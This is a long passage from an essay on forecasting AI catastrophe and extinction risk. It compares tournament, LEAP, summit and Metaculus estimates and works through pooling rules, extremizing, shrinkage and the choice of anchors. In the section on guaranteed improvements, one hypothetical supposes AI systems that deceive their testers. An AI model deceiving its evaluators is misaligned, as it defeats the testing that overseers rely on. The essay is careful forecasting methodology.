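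They also expected powerful AI sooner. The median attendee gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2033, defined as AI that can do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median LEAP expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and expected this in 2050 if it happens. LEAP's definition covers only non-physical work, which should make it easier to meet. LEAP experts think a catastrophe by 2100 is five times as likely with rapid progress as with slow progress, so different expectations about speed could explain part of the gap between the two groups' risk estimates.

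Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from anyone who wants to take part, has several relevant questions. The best known is *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* (jzima, 2017). In November 2025, about 1,700 forecasters put the chance at 1%. A narrower question is *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000* (lbiii, 2024), which 76 forecasters put at 2% in October 2025.

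These two answers are hard to reconcile. If extinction from any cause has a 1% chance, then in at least half of the cases where AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people, some of them or their descendants must still be alive in 2100. *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (will_aldred, 2024) also stood at 2%, although Metaculus forecasters expect AGI around 2033. The forum post *Is it so much to ask* criticizes similar conflicts in older figures. Metaculus then gave extinction a 0.3% chance, but its answers to a series of linked questions implied a 12% chance that the population would fall by more than 95%.

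The linked questions can also be combined into an estimate for AI. Forecasters gave a 35% chance that the population will fall by at least 10% within some five-year period before 2100. By June 2026 they gave a 25% chance that a global catastrophe, if one happens, will be due to AI, and a 30% chance that an AI catastrophe would reduce the population by 95% or more. Multiplying the first two probabilities gives an 8.8% chance of an AI catastrophe, and including the third gives a 2.6% chance of one that kills nearly everyone. These estimates combine forecasts from different months and different groups, with 413 people answering the first question, 468 the second and 329 the third.

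Metaculus forecasters also have little incentive to take extinction seriously. A person who predicts it correctly won't be alive to receive any points, so anyone who cares about their score should enter the lowest probability the site allows. This probably makes the 1% too low, but nobody can say by how much.

### The 2022 tournament

The best-known comparison between experts and forecasters is still the tournament, which had 169 participants and ended a month before the release of ChatGPT. The table shows the median estimates of AI risk by 2100 from 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts.

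| Event | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left) | 0.38% | 3% |
| Catastrophe (more than 10% of people die within five years) | 2.13% | 12% |

The experts' median is about eight times the superforecasters' for extinction and nearly six times theirs for catastrophe. Members of each group also disagreed enormously with one another. Some superforecasters put extinction from AI at exactly zero, and among the rest, the highest estimate was about 100 billion times the lowest. A person who moves toward the superforecasters' median of 0.38% for extinction is therefore moving toward the middle of a very wide range of opinions.

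Comparing these results with LEAP's shows how much the choice of experts matters. For a catastrophe of the same size by 2050, the tournament's AI experts gave 5% and the superforecasters gave 0.73%. In 2026, after more than three years of fast progress in AI, LEAP's experts gave 2%. The difference between the two expert groups is probably due to the institute recruiting different people, since that progress is unlikely to have made experts less worried. About 42% of all the experts in the tournament had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, in which AI risk is a major concern, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

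Superforecasters may also have changed their views since they gave the 0.38% estimate in 2022. LEAP participants rate how important AI will be by 2040 on a scale by Nate Silver, which puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, so the gap between the groups shrank by about half.

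### Thirty-eight questions with known answers

One natural way to choose between the groups is to check which has been more accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares them on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions whose outcomes were known by 2025. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields did almost equally well. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance.

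The results support part of the argument for deference. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts. Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual superforecasters and experts didn't beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. Even the median forecast was no more accurate than extending the trend.

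Both groups badly underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probabilities they gave to the outcomes that occurred. The first three rows cover tests of language models, and the last covers AI systems' gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
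| Score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts gave each outcome two to four times as much probability as the superforecasters did. If the four results were independent, together they would be 65 times as likely under the experts' probabilities as under the superforecasters'. They aren't, because a person who underestimated language models in general would have been surprised by all four. Treating them as one or two surprises is safer, and still favours the experts on this subject.

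The superforecasters were more accurate than the experts on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Superforecasters expected less change than experts in both fields, which made them less accurate on AI but more accurate on climate technology. The two groups' similar overall accuracy may therefore hide a difference in how much change they tend to expect, which matters a lot for AI.

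Newer forecasts of AI progress may also be too low. When LEAP's spring survey opened on April 20, 2026, the best AI systems could complete software tasks that take a human expert 1.5 hours, succeeding 80% of the time. The median expert expected that task length to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On May 8, while the survey was still open, the testing organisation METR reported 3.1 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model.

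### From benchmarks to extinction

Expecting faster AI progress is a reason to raise the superforecasters' 0.38% anchor, but LEAP's figures suggest that it would close only part of the gap with the experts' 3%. If superforecasters went from being certain of slow progress to being certain of rapid progress, and this multiplied their estimate by five, as it does for LEAP's experts, 0.38% would become 1.9%.

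As in the 22-person project, the rest of the gap probably comes from disagreement about what happens once very capable AI exists, and predicting the score on a mathematics test is little help in judging that.

The institute also divided the participants by their accuracy on the resolved questions and compared the groups' estimates of long-run risks. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

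This could mean that skill at short-run forecasting doesn't help with questions about extinction. It could also mean that the skill does help, but the 38 questions were too few, or people's answers to them too similar, to reveal it. A resolved question favours one person over another only to the extent that their forecasts differed. If worried and unworried people give the same probabilities for the next three years, the events of those years can't favour either group.

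Humanity's survival so far is also almost useless for judging which group is more accurate, because both groups thought it very likely. In the tournament, superforecasters put extinction from AI by 2030 at 0.0001% and experts put it at 0.02%. Survival to 2030 would therefore be only 1.0002 times as likely under the superforecasters' estimate as under the experts'.

Forecasts of many separate rare events would provide a better test. Suppose one group gave each of a hundred independent events a 3% chance and the other gave each a 0.38% chance. If none of them happened, that would favour the lower estimates by about 14 to 1. Someone could assemble such a list from smaller disasters, such as dam failures, but a group that forecasts those accurately could still be wrong about AI.

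The tournament also measured how well people predicted one another's forecasts. Those who were best at this gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. The institute is testing whether this skill indicates who forecasts the distant future reliably. For now, the skill is mainly evidence that these people understand what others think.

Another group of questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and experts at 9%. The answer will be evidence about the speed of AI progress, but again not directly about the danger.

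AI systems now raise the same issue. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) writes that AI forecasters equal or beat the best humans on traditional forecasting questions, but that people don't yet know how this success declines on less traditional ones. Someone could consider such a system a very accurate peer on elections and still have little idea how far to trust it on extinction.

### How people join each group

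All of these medians depend on who took part, and selection alone can produce a large difference even if nobody reasons badly. Suppose 90% of AI researchers put the risk at 2% and 10% put it at 30%, and that researchers in the second group are 20 times as likely to take a job in existential risk. About 69% of the people in those jobs will then put the risk at 30%. The median will be 2% among all researchers and 30% among those who work on existential risk.

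This is a good reason not to treat the summit's 25% as the view of experts in general, but it doesn't show that 25% is wrong. The median partly reflects knowledge that others lack if people joined the field because they studied the arguments closely and found them convincing, but not if they joined because they already found the idea gripping. Most people in the field probably joined partly for each reason.

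Superforecasters are a selected group too. They earned the title by forecasting questions that were typically resolved within about two years. Dramatic events rarely happen in such a short time, so people who start by assuming that little will change do well. That assumption may be much worse over 75 years.

According to a commenter on the tournament's announcement, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The commenter suspected that the experts who stayed were unusually open to unorthodox ideas, and therefore more willing to accept arguments about extinction. This is plausible, but checking it would require a personality test of the participants.

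### Shared sources

The calculation that gave a weight of 0.997 assumes that everyone's errors are independent, but people who think about AI risk often read the same books, follow the same writers and know one another. If an argument in a popular book is wrong, thousands of readers may make the same mistake, and averaging their estimates won't remove it.

Statisticians describe this with the correlation, ρ, between any two people's errors. The average of n people is then only as accurate as the average of

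n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent people. With a correlation of 0.2, LEAP's 339 experts are worth about five independent ones, and adding a million more would hardly help, since the number can never exceed 1/ρ. A person whose own errors are independent of theirs should then use a weight of about 0.83 instead of 0.997. Someone at 90% with an anchor of 2% would end at about 17%, not 2.3%. The correlation of 0.2 is only an example, because nobody can measure errors about AI catastrophe without knowing the right answer.

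Some of the shared sources are earlier estimates. The tournament's background material on AI risk listed seven previous forecasts, four of which were 5%. The superforecasters' median of 0.38% shows that they didn't just copy the 5% figure, but it may have influenced others. Question wording is another source of shared error, since every respondent to a survey sees the same wording. The AI Impacts surveys and the comparison of percentages with odds both found wording effects.

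Deference can keep a survey's median from reflecting new information. If slightly more than half of the respondents don't trust their own judgment and repeat the last published median, 5%, the new median will also be 5%, whatever the others have learned since. The next people who defer will then see two surveys that agree. To prevent this, a survey could ask people for the estimate they would give before taking anyone else's opinion into account.

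One person can make the same mistake. If someone arrived at 25% by reading the work of summit attendees, their estimate isn't independent of the summit's. They have little reason to feel more confident when they find that the summit's median is also 25%.

### Different questions

The table shows why it would be a mistake to rank these medians and pick the middle one.

| Group | Date and sample | Event | Median |
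|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters | 2022, 88 people | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Tournament AI experts | 2022, 29 people | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
| LEAP experts | 2026, panel of 339 | AI kills over 10% of people by 2100, slow progress | 2% |
| LEAP experts | 2026, panel of 339 | AI kills over 10% of people by 2100, rapid progress | 10% |
| Summit attendees | 2026, 59 people | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100, any cause | 25% |

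The summit attendees' figure of 25% is about 66 times the superforecasters' 0.38%, but the summit's question covered a much broader event, included causes other than AI, and was asked more than three years later. Someone could consistently give 0.38% for extinction from AI and 25% for the summit's question if they thought that people would probably survive but lose control.

Differing definitions of "catastrophe" can cause even more confusion. In *Prioritizing Risks from AI*, 272 experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030 if things continue as usual. LEAP's figure for the same year is 0.3%, but its definition requires over 800 million deaths, while the study's catastrophes could include a million deaths or $100 billion in losses.

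A rough conversion is sometimes possible. In the tournament, the median for extinction was 18% of the median for catastrophe among superforecasters and 25% among AI experts. If similar ratios hold for LEAP's experts, their medians imply a 0.4% to 0.5% chance of extinction with slow progress and 1.8% to 2.5% with rapid progress. (A ratio of two medians can differ from the typical person's ratio, so these are only approximate.)

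Someone who puts extinction from AI at 1% and moves halfway to the anchor ends between 1.4% and 1.8% with the converted figures for rapid progress. Using the 10% directly would take them to 5.5%, mostly because they would be moving toward the probability of a different event. No similar ratio can convert the summit's 25% into a probability of extinction from AI, since the attendees gave one number for everything from a nuclear war that kills everyone to a peaceful loss of control.

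## Pooling rules and the anchor inside them

To use "the forecasters' view" as an anchor, you have to combine many estimates into one. A formula that does this is called a pooling rule, and two reasonable rules can give very different answers. In the AI Impacts survey, for example, the mean was 16.2% and the median was 5%.

Suppose five forecasters put the probability of AI catastrophe at 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 80%. The arithmetic mean is their sum divided by five, or 21.2%. The median is the middle forecast, 5%. For the geometric mean of odds, each probability p first becomes odds, o = p/(1 − p), and then

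pooled odds = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n)

The five odds are about 0.001, 0.0101, 0.0526, 0.25 and 4. The fifth root of their product is 0.0556, a probability of 5.3%. Averaging the log-odds gives the same result.

Someone at 1% who moves halfway to the panel's view ends at 11.1% with the mean, but at about 3% with either of the other rules. Those two rules give similar results here only by coincidence, as changing one forecast shows.

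| Panel | Arithmetic mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 21.2% | 5% | 5.3% |
| The 80% becomes 99% | 25% | 5% | 9.6% |
| The 0.1% becomes one in a million | 21.2% | 5% | 1.4% |

The mean depends mostly on the highest forecasts. The person at 80% contributes 16 of its 21.2 points, so the mean would still be 16% if everyone else said zero. The geometric mean of odds is very sensitive to forecasts near 0% or 100%, but a stray forecast near 50% moves it less than it moves the mean. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes an AI system that answers each question five times. If four runs give 95% and a failed run gives 50%, the mean drops by 9 percentage points and the geometric mean of odds by about 4.

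A forecast of exactly zero makes the pooled odds zero, even if the other forecasts are high. Some superforecasters in the 2022 tournament put extinction from AI at zero. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) return 0% in such cases, unless another forecaster says 100%, when they return 50%. Analysts can instead replace zeros with a small number, but the pooled forecast then depends on which number they choose. If the lowest forecaster on the panel had said zero, a floor of 0.01% would give a pool of 3.4%, and a floor of 0.0001% would give 1.4%.

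### When each rule is correct

Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, work out when common pooling rules give exactly the right probability. The arithmetic mean is right when the forecasts describe alternative cases, only one of which applies. For example, a question about "Cambridge" might be equally likely to mean the English city or the American one. If the probability of a yes answer is 30% for one city and 80% for the other, the overall probability is 55%.

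Each forecaster on the panel may have a different account of how advanced AI will behave, with exactly one account true and each equally likely to be the true one. If so, 21.2% is correct, and the 80% forecast deserves its large influence.

The geometric mean of odds is right when everyone reports on the same evidence and gives the same answer, but so are the other two rules. It can also be right for forecasters who are overconfident to a particular degree. The median makes most sense when some answers are probably blunders, such as a misplaced decimal point. But it also ignores changes that aren't blunders. If the person at 20% learned something alarming and went to 79%, the median would stay at 5%.

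Pooling can also bring back partition dependence. Suppose one forecaster gives extinction 1% and survival without human control 9%, and another gives 40% and 10%. Pooling each outcome separately with the geometric mean of odds gives 7.6% and 9.5%, a total of 17.1%. But if each forecaster first adds their own two numbers, they get 10% and 50%, which pool to 25%. The arithmetic mean is 30% either way. The median can have the same problem, as it did with the five outcomes on the AI Impacts list.

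### Why an average can be too timid

Pooling can lose evidence even when every forecaster reasons perfectly. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, illustrate this with a coin for which every bias is equally likely. Two people each see a different flip, and both flips land heads. Each should give the next flip a 2/3 chance of heads, so their average is also 2/3. But the two flips together support a 3/4 chance.

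The average is too close to 1/2 because each person moved only as far from 1/2 as one flip justifies. Multiplying its distance from 1/2 by 1.5 gives the right answer. This is called extremizing, the reverse of shrinkage. If both people had watched the same flip, they would have only one piece of evidence between them, and the average of 2/3 would be correct.

*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) gives this as one of its two reasons for extremizing. This reason applies to all three rules, because forecasters who allow for their own ignorance don't allow for what the others know.

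The other reason is that probabilities can't go below 0% or above 100%. Someone whose considered view is 2% can err upward by 30 percentage points but downward by only 2, so random errors tend to push the arithmetic mean toward 50%. This doesn't happen to the median, or arguably to the mean of the log-odds.

The two distortions can have different anchors. Random error pulls the mean toward the middle of the scale, so the correction moves it away from 50%. Unshared evidence leaves the pooled estimate too close to the forecasters' starting probability, which could be any value.

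### Moving away from what?

On the log-odds scale, extremizing by a factor d away from an anchor a means

log-odds(new) = log-odds(a) + d × (log-odds(pool) − log-odds(a))

This is the same curve as Zhang and Maloney's correction for individuals, but with a slope above 1.

The panel's pooled estimate of 5.3% has log-odds of −2.89. Suppose we multiply its distance from the anchor, in log-odds, by 1.5. If the anchor is 50%, which has log-odds of 0, the result is −4.33, or 1.3%. If the anchor is a base rate of 1%, which has log-odds of −4.60, the pooled estimate goes from 1.71 above the anchor to 2.56 above it, which is 11.5%.

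| Anchor | 5.3% after extremizing by 1.5 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3% |
| 20% | 2.6% |
| 5.3% | 5.3% |
| 1% | 11.5% |
| 0.1% | 29.3% |

Forecasters who started at 50% and arrived near 5% have mostly seen evidence against catastrophe, so combining their evidence should lower the estimate further. If they started at 1% instead, they have mostly seen evidence for catastrophe, and combining it should raise the estimate. A lower anchor therefore gives a higher result when evidence is combined this way, but a lower result with shrinkage.

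Much of the work on extremizing assumes an anchor of 50%. In *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014) developed a formula with one adjustable number, the factor d, and applied it to forecasts by over 1,300 experts. Multiplying log-odds by d with no other term leaves 50% unchanged and moves every other probability away from it. In *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts*, Satopää and Ungar (2015) argued that a weighted average should instead move away from the "marginal mean", the average outcome before anyone sees evidence, which is far below 50% for a rare event.

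Neyman and Roughgarden asked how far to move if nobody knows how much the forecasters' evidence overlaps. Their answer depends on the number of forecasters, k:

d = k(√(3k² − 3k + 1) − 2)/(k² − k − 1)

This is 1.29 for two forecasters and 1.53 for five, and it approaches √3, or about 1.73, for large groups.

A pooling rule can be judged by how much of an ideal forecaster's improvement over the starting point it guarantees, where the ideal forecaster has everyone's evidence. With five forecasters, trusting one at random guarantees 20% of that improvement, and averaging guarantees 33.6%. No rule that uses only the forecasts can guarantee more than 36%. Extremizing the average guarantees 41.2%, but it requires knowing the starting point.

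The guarantee requires each new piece of evidence to be worth less the more evidence a person already has. This condition could fail for AI. One person might know that a company is about to release a system, and another that systems of that type deceive their testers. Neither fact may be very alarming alone, but together they are. Applying the guarantee to log-odds also goes beyond the proof, because Neyman and Roughgarden proved it for numerical estimates, such as economic growth, using the arithmetic mean.

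Their factor is a compromise between two extremes. If the forecasters share all their evidence, d should be 1. If they have entirely separate evidence and the same prior, the right method is to multiply their odds and remove the extra copies of the prior. Tammet and colleagues give the formula for two forecasters, which divides the product by the prior odds once. Five forecasters require four divisions, which is the same as setting d at 5. The panel's forecasts would then imply a 98% chance of catastrophe with a prior of 1%, and about one in 1.9 million with a prior of 50%.

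### Tests on questions with known answers

The choice of anchor makes a measurable difference even for ordinary questions. In *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, Sevilla (2021) compared pooling rules on 899 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, 36% of which resolved as yes. All the rules give more weight to recent forecasts. The log score in the table is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. Lower is better for both scores.

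| Pooling rule | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.122 | 0.392 |
| Median | 0.121 | 0.381 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.116 | 0.370 |
| The same, extremized away from 50% | 0.111 | 0.351 |
| The same, extremized away from 36% | 0.106 | 0.340 |

For the last two rows, Sevilla used Neyman and Roughgarden's factor. The 36% rate was known only in hindsight, though he found signs that it is fairly stable over time.

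These anchors are close together compared with the candidate anchors for AI catastrophe. With a factor of 1.5, replacing an anchor of 50% with 36% multiplies the final odds by 1.33, but replacing it with 1% multiplies them by about 10.

Results for AI forecasters are mixed. In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur and colleagues (2025) ran their system ten times on each question in a set from ForecastBench, a collection of questions from prediction markets and public datasets. A single run had a Brier score of 0.1182. The mean and median of the ten runs scored almost the same, at 0.1140 and 0.1138. Multiplying the mean's log-odds by √3, a form of Platt scaling with 50% as the anchor, improved the score to 0.1076.

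More recently, *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) tested a forecaster based on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 on 243 market questions and 1,344 dataset questions. Platt scaling made the forecaster's Brier score 1.68% worse, while James–Stein shrinkage made it 0.88% better. A correction that helps one forecaster may therefore harm another.

Peng and colleagues paired AI forecasters from a group of 70 and checked how often a pair's combined forecast did at least as well as the best single forecaster in its comparison group. They excluded that best forecaster from the pairs. Across 1,121 pairs, the arithmetic mean did at least as well 6.2% of the time, the geometric mean of odds 4.6%, and a weighted sum of probabilities, with weights learned from other questions, 28.1%.

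That weighted sum also has an anchor, because its weights don't have to add up to 1. If they add up to 0.9, the rule takes a weighted average and shrinks it a tenth of the way toward 0%. Peng and colleagues also learned weights for log-odds, where a total of 0.9 shrinks the pool toward 50%. That version succeeded 7.5% of the time. The different anchors could explain some of the gap in success rates, but the study doesn't isolate their effect.

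These results aren't much evidence about events with a probability near 1%. In the AIA Forecaster tests, most of the gain from extremizing came from forecasts between 20% and 40% and between 60% and 80%. The Brier score also gives very small penalties for errors near zero. If the true chance is 1%, a forecast of 0.1% adds 0.00008 to the expected score, while a forecast of 50% when the true chance is 60% adds 0.01, over 120 times as much. On the log score, the penalty for the second error is only about 1.4 times as large as for the first. A useful test for rare events would therefore need the log score and very many questions, since most of the events wouldn't happen.

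### Shrinking individuals and extremizing groups

It is consistent to tell each forecaster to be less extreme and then make the group's average more extreme, because the two adjustments correct different errors. Shrinkage corrects for noise and overconfidence in one person's estimate, and extremizing restores evidence that averaging loses. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2022), in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, make a similar distinction when they split the benefits of pooling into effects on bias, information and noise.

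Both errors can occur together. Suppose two forecasters start at 50%, and each has separate evidence that alone justifies 80%, or odds of 4. Both are overconfident and double their log-odds, so each says 94%, or odds of 16. Shrinking each estimate halfway to 50% on the log-odds scale restores the 80%. Combining their evidence then multiplies 4 by 4, which gives odds of 16 again. The two corrections cancel, so the plain geometric mean of the forecasters' original odds gives the right answer.

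If both adjustments use the same anchor, the pool's distance from it in log-odds is multiplied by (1 − w) × d. With w = 0.4 and d = 1.5, that is 0.9, so the group's forecast should hardly move. There is some evidence for making the corrections in this order. In *Forecast Aggregation via Recalibration*, Turner and colleagues (2014) found that recalibrating individual forecasts and then averaging their log-odds improved the Brier score by 26.7% compared with simple averaging.

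Shrinking toward one anchor and then extremizing away from another can badly distort the estimate. The table shows how the panel's 5.3% changes if an analyst shrinks everyone's log-odds halfway to the first anchor and then extremizes the pooled log-odds away from the second by a factor of 1.5.

| | Extremize away from 50% | Extremize away from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Shrink toward 50% | 10.3% | 53.3% |
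| Shrink toward 1% | 0.4% | 3.5% |

If both anchors represent what the forecasters would have believed before seeing any evidence, they should be the same number, so they can't be 53.3% and 0.4%.

Shrinkage is appropriate when a person's estimate is noisier or more confident than their evidence justifies, they haven't already allowed for this, and there is a good reason for the anchor. Extremizing is appropriate when forecasters start from a common probability, learn different things, and each move only as far as their own evidence warrants.

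People who forecast AI catastrophe don't fit that second description well. They mostly read the same arguments and disagree about how convincing those arguments are. They also start from different estimates, as the two groups in the 22-person project did, so there is no single value to move the pool away from.

In a comment on Sevilla's post, Neyman suggested extremizing less when forecasts are close together, because the forecasters probably share more information. Extremizing more when forecasts are far apart is risky for estimates of AI catastrophe. A range from 0.1% to 80% might reflect separate evidence, but it could equally come from different priors or noise, which aren't reasons to extremize.

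Another commenter proposed finding the missing starting point by asking well-calibrated people who know little about the subject and haven't researched it, then moving the experts' pool away from their answer. The tournament's superforecasters can't provide that starting point, because they had spent months discussing AI risk with the experts, and their 0.38% already reflects much of the experts' evidence. Using it anyway, and moving the AI experts' median of 3% away from it by a factor of 1.5, would give about 8%.

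## Choosing among anchors, mixing them, or giving a range

A pooled forecast is another possible anchor, and the candidates range from about 0.03% to 93%. Nobody has a formula for choosing the right one, but a person can check each candidate for defects before moving an estimate toward it.

### What to check

The anchor should cover the same event and period as the estimate. For example, the summit attendees' 25% includes risks from causes other than AI, so doubt about one's own judgment doesn't justify moving an estimate of extinction from AI toward it.

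The anchor should also be new to the person, or they will count the same evidence twice. Suppose someone's own reasoning gives 18%, and they average that with an expert median of 2% to get 10%. If a friend then tells them to be humble and they move halfway to the experts again, they end at 6%. They have now given the experts three-quarters of the weight while thinking they gave them half. To check, they can ask whether their 10% would have been different if the experts' median had been 20%. If so, the median is already in their estimate.

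Base rates need more care, because people often start from one. Suppose someone starts at 1%, finds evidence that is 11 times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't, and arrives at 10%. They can reasonably move back toward 1% if they decide they overrated the evidence. Moving halfway in log-odds gives 3.2%, the same as using a factor of 3.3 instead of 11. But if they already allowed for their own bias when they chose the factor of 11, moving back discounts the evidence twice.

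The anchor needs to come from a source with a track record on similar questions. Moving an estimate toward a poorly informed value is likely to increase the error, and without a track record, nobody can tell whether the value is well informed. For example, a city's rainfall record easily meets this requirement as an anchor for tomorrow's chance of rain.

Finally, the anchor should change little under another reasonable way of dividing up the outcomes or selecting the past cases. If two equally reasonable choices give anchors of 10% and 50%, the difference comes from the choice rather than the evidence, and with w at 0.5 it changes the final estimate by 20 percentage points.

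| Anchor | Same event and period | New to the person | Relevant record | Stable under redescription |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Only in form | Often not | None | No |
| Equal division | If the list includes the event | Often not | None | No |
| Base rate | Rarely | Varies | Past cases of disputed relevance | No |
| Expert median | If the question matches | Often not | Short-run questions only | Partly |
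| Forecaster aggregate | If the question matches | Varies | Short-run questions only | Partly |

None of the five anchors passes every test. People can apply 50% to any event, but someone who uses it both for extinction by 2030 and for extinction by 2100 implies there is no chance of extinction between those years. Both 50% and equal division may also have influenced the estimate already, since people who are unsure tend toward equal division. The value that equal division gives also depends entirely on the list of outcomes.

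Unlike the other candidates, base rates come from things that really happened. But the reference class of inventions gives 1%, while the class of successor species gives 93%, and neither figure is for a catastrophe by a particular date.

The medians and aggregates do best as anchors. A person can look for a survey that asked exactly their question and check whether they have already used its answer. These numbers still depend on how the question is worded, which experts are chosen and how their answers are pooled, though usually less than equal division depends on how the possibilities are described. Their worst defect is their track record, since the tournament participants' accuracy on short-run questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-run risk.

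### Ten anchors and two estimates

The table applies ten anchors to the estimates from the opening example, with w at 0.5. It treats those estimates as chances of extinction from AI by 2100 and marks the anchors that concern something else.

| Anchor | Value | How the event differs | The 90% estimate becomes | The 1% estimate becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successor species | 93% | Replacement of a species, no deadline | 91.4% | 46.9% |
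| Even odds | 50% | Same | 70% | 25.5% |
| Equal division among three outcomes | 33.3% | Same | 61.7% | 17.2% |
| Summit attendees, 2026 | 25% | All causes, includes disempowerment | 57.5% | 13% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | 10% | Over 10% of people die, assumes rapid progress | 50% | 5.5% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | 5% | Includes disempowerment, no deadline | 47.5% | 3% |
| Tournament AI experts, 2022 | 3% | Same | 46.5% | 2% |
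| Metaculus, 2025 | 2% | Same | 46% | 1.5% |
| Major inventions | 1% | Any invention, no deadline | 45.5% | 1% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | 0.38% | Same | 45.2% | 0.7% |

Leaving out the anchors for different events removes half of the rows, including the highest. The other five still range from 0.38% to 50%. If the person also drops 50% and 33.3%, because those two depend on how the person lists the outcomes, the remaining anchors are 0.38%, 2% and 3%.

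The choice among these three hardly matters for the person at 90%, because each leads to about 46%. The person at 1% still can't tell whether to go up or down, because their result is between 0.7% and 2%, depending on the choice. That difference is small in percentage points, but the highest result is nearly three times the lowest.

### Mixing anchors

Someone who can't choose a single anchor can give each one a weight and take the average:

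mixed anchor = v₁ × a₁ + v₂ × a₂ + … + vₙ × aₙ

Here a₁ to aₙ are the anchors, and the weights v₁ to vₙ are positive and add up to 1. Each weight could be the person's credence that its anchor is the right one. The arithmetic mean suits that case, where exactly one of several accounts is correct.

The three remaining anchors, 0.38%, 2% and 3%, average 1.8%. Suppose the person isn't sure they were right to drop 50% and gives it a weight of 0.1, with the rest on the 1.8%. The mixed anchor is then 6.6%, of which 5 points come from the 50%. A weight of 0.05 gives 4.2%, and 0.2 gives 11.4%. If the person can defend a weight between 0.05 and 0.2, they have narrowed the range from 0.38%–50% to about 4%–11%.

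They might try to avoid that burden by weighting all the anchors equally. The five anchors in the table that concern the same event average 17.7%. But the AI experts, the superforecasters and the Metaculus forecasters have probably read many of the same arguments. If the person counts them as one source, the five anchors become three and the average rises to 28.4%. The result of equal weighting therefore depends on how the person divides up the list of anchors, which is partition dependence again.

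For ordinary questions, data can supply the weights. A weather service could test different mixes of last year's average and two computer models against past rainfall, and use the mix that would have predicted it best. Nobody can do this for extinction. Someone who doubts their weights could shrink those toward an anchor too, but they would then have to choose that anchor.

A mixed anchor can't be lower than the lowest anchor or higher than the highest. If all the anchors are below 3%, no mix will produce 10%, even if 10% is right. Mixing keeps people from relying entirely on one bad anchor, but it doesn't correct the error when every anchor is too low.

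### Norton on complete ignorance

All of these methods assume that a person who sets their own arguments aside still has some probability to fall back on. Norton (2008), in *Ignorance and Indifference*, argues that a completely ignorant person has none, because no probability distribution can represent complete ignorance. He borrows Keynes's example of a man who comes from France, Ireland or Great Britain.

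1. A person has no idea which of the three countries is right, so they believe each to the same degree.
2. They also have no idea whether the man comes from France or from the British Isles (Ireland or Great Britain), so they believe those two to the same degree.
3. France is the same country in both comparisons. They must therefore believe "Ireland", "Great Britain" and "Ireland or Great Britain" all to the same degree.

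Probabilities can't work this way. The probability of "Ireland or Great Britain" is the sum of the probabilities of each, so all three could be equal only if they were zero. France's probability would then also be zero, and the total would be 0% instead of 100%.

Most writers blame the principle of indifference for such contradictions. Norton thinks the principle is close to a platitude, and blames the assumption that a state of belief must be a probability distribution. Without that assumption, there is no contradiction, and the person has the same degree of belief, which Norton calls I, in every claim that could be either true or false.

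Norton also reaches this result with a story about two code books. Someone expects a coded message about land and sea. The number 6 means "sea" in one book and "not sea" in the other. A completely ignorant person should believe message 6 to the same degree whichever book is in use, so they should believe "sea" and "not sea" equally. The same goes for every other claim and its negation. Norton adds the mild condition that a claim never has less support than another claim that implies it. It follows that all the uncertain claims share one degree of belief.

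For AI, this means that a completely ignorant person believes "extinction", "survival without human control" and "one of those two" all to degree I. The shrinkage formula can't use I, because it isn't a number. Someone who moves toward 50% because they know nothing is therefore claiming to know something. As Norton points out, a person can properly give equal probabilities only if they know enough to say which list of outcomes is right.

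The degree I isn't much use for making estimates, because Bayes' theorem doesn't apply to it. Norton says it suits reasoning about certain physical systems that don't obey deterministic laws. People who estimate the risk from AI, however, aren't completely ignorant. His argument removes one common reason for choosing 50%, but it doesn't rule out assigning a probability when people have some evidence.

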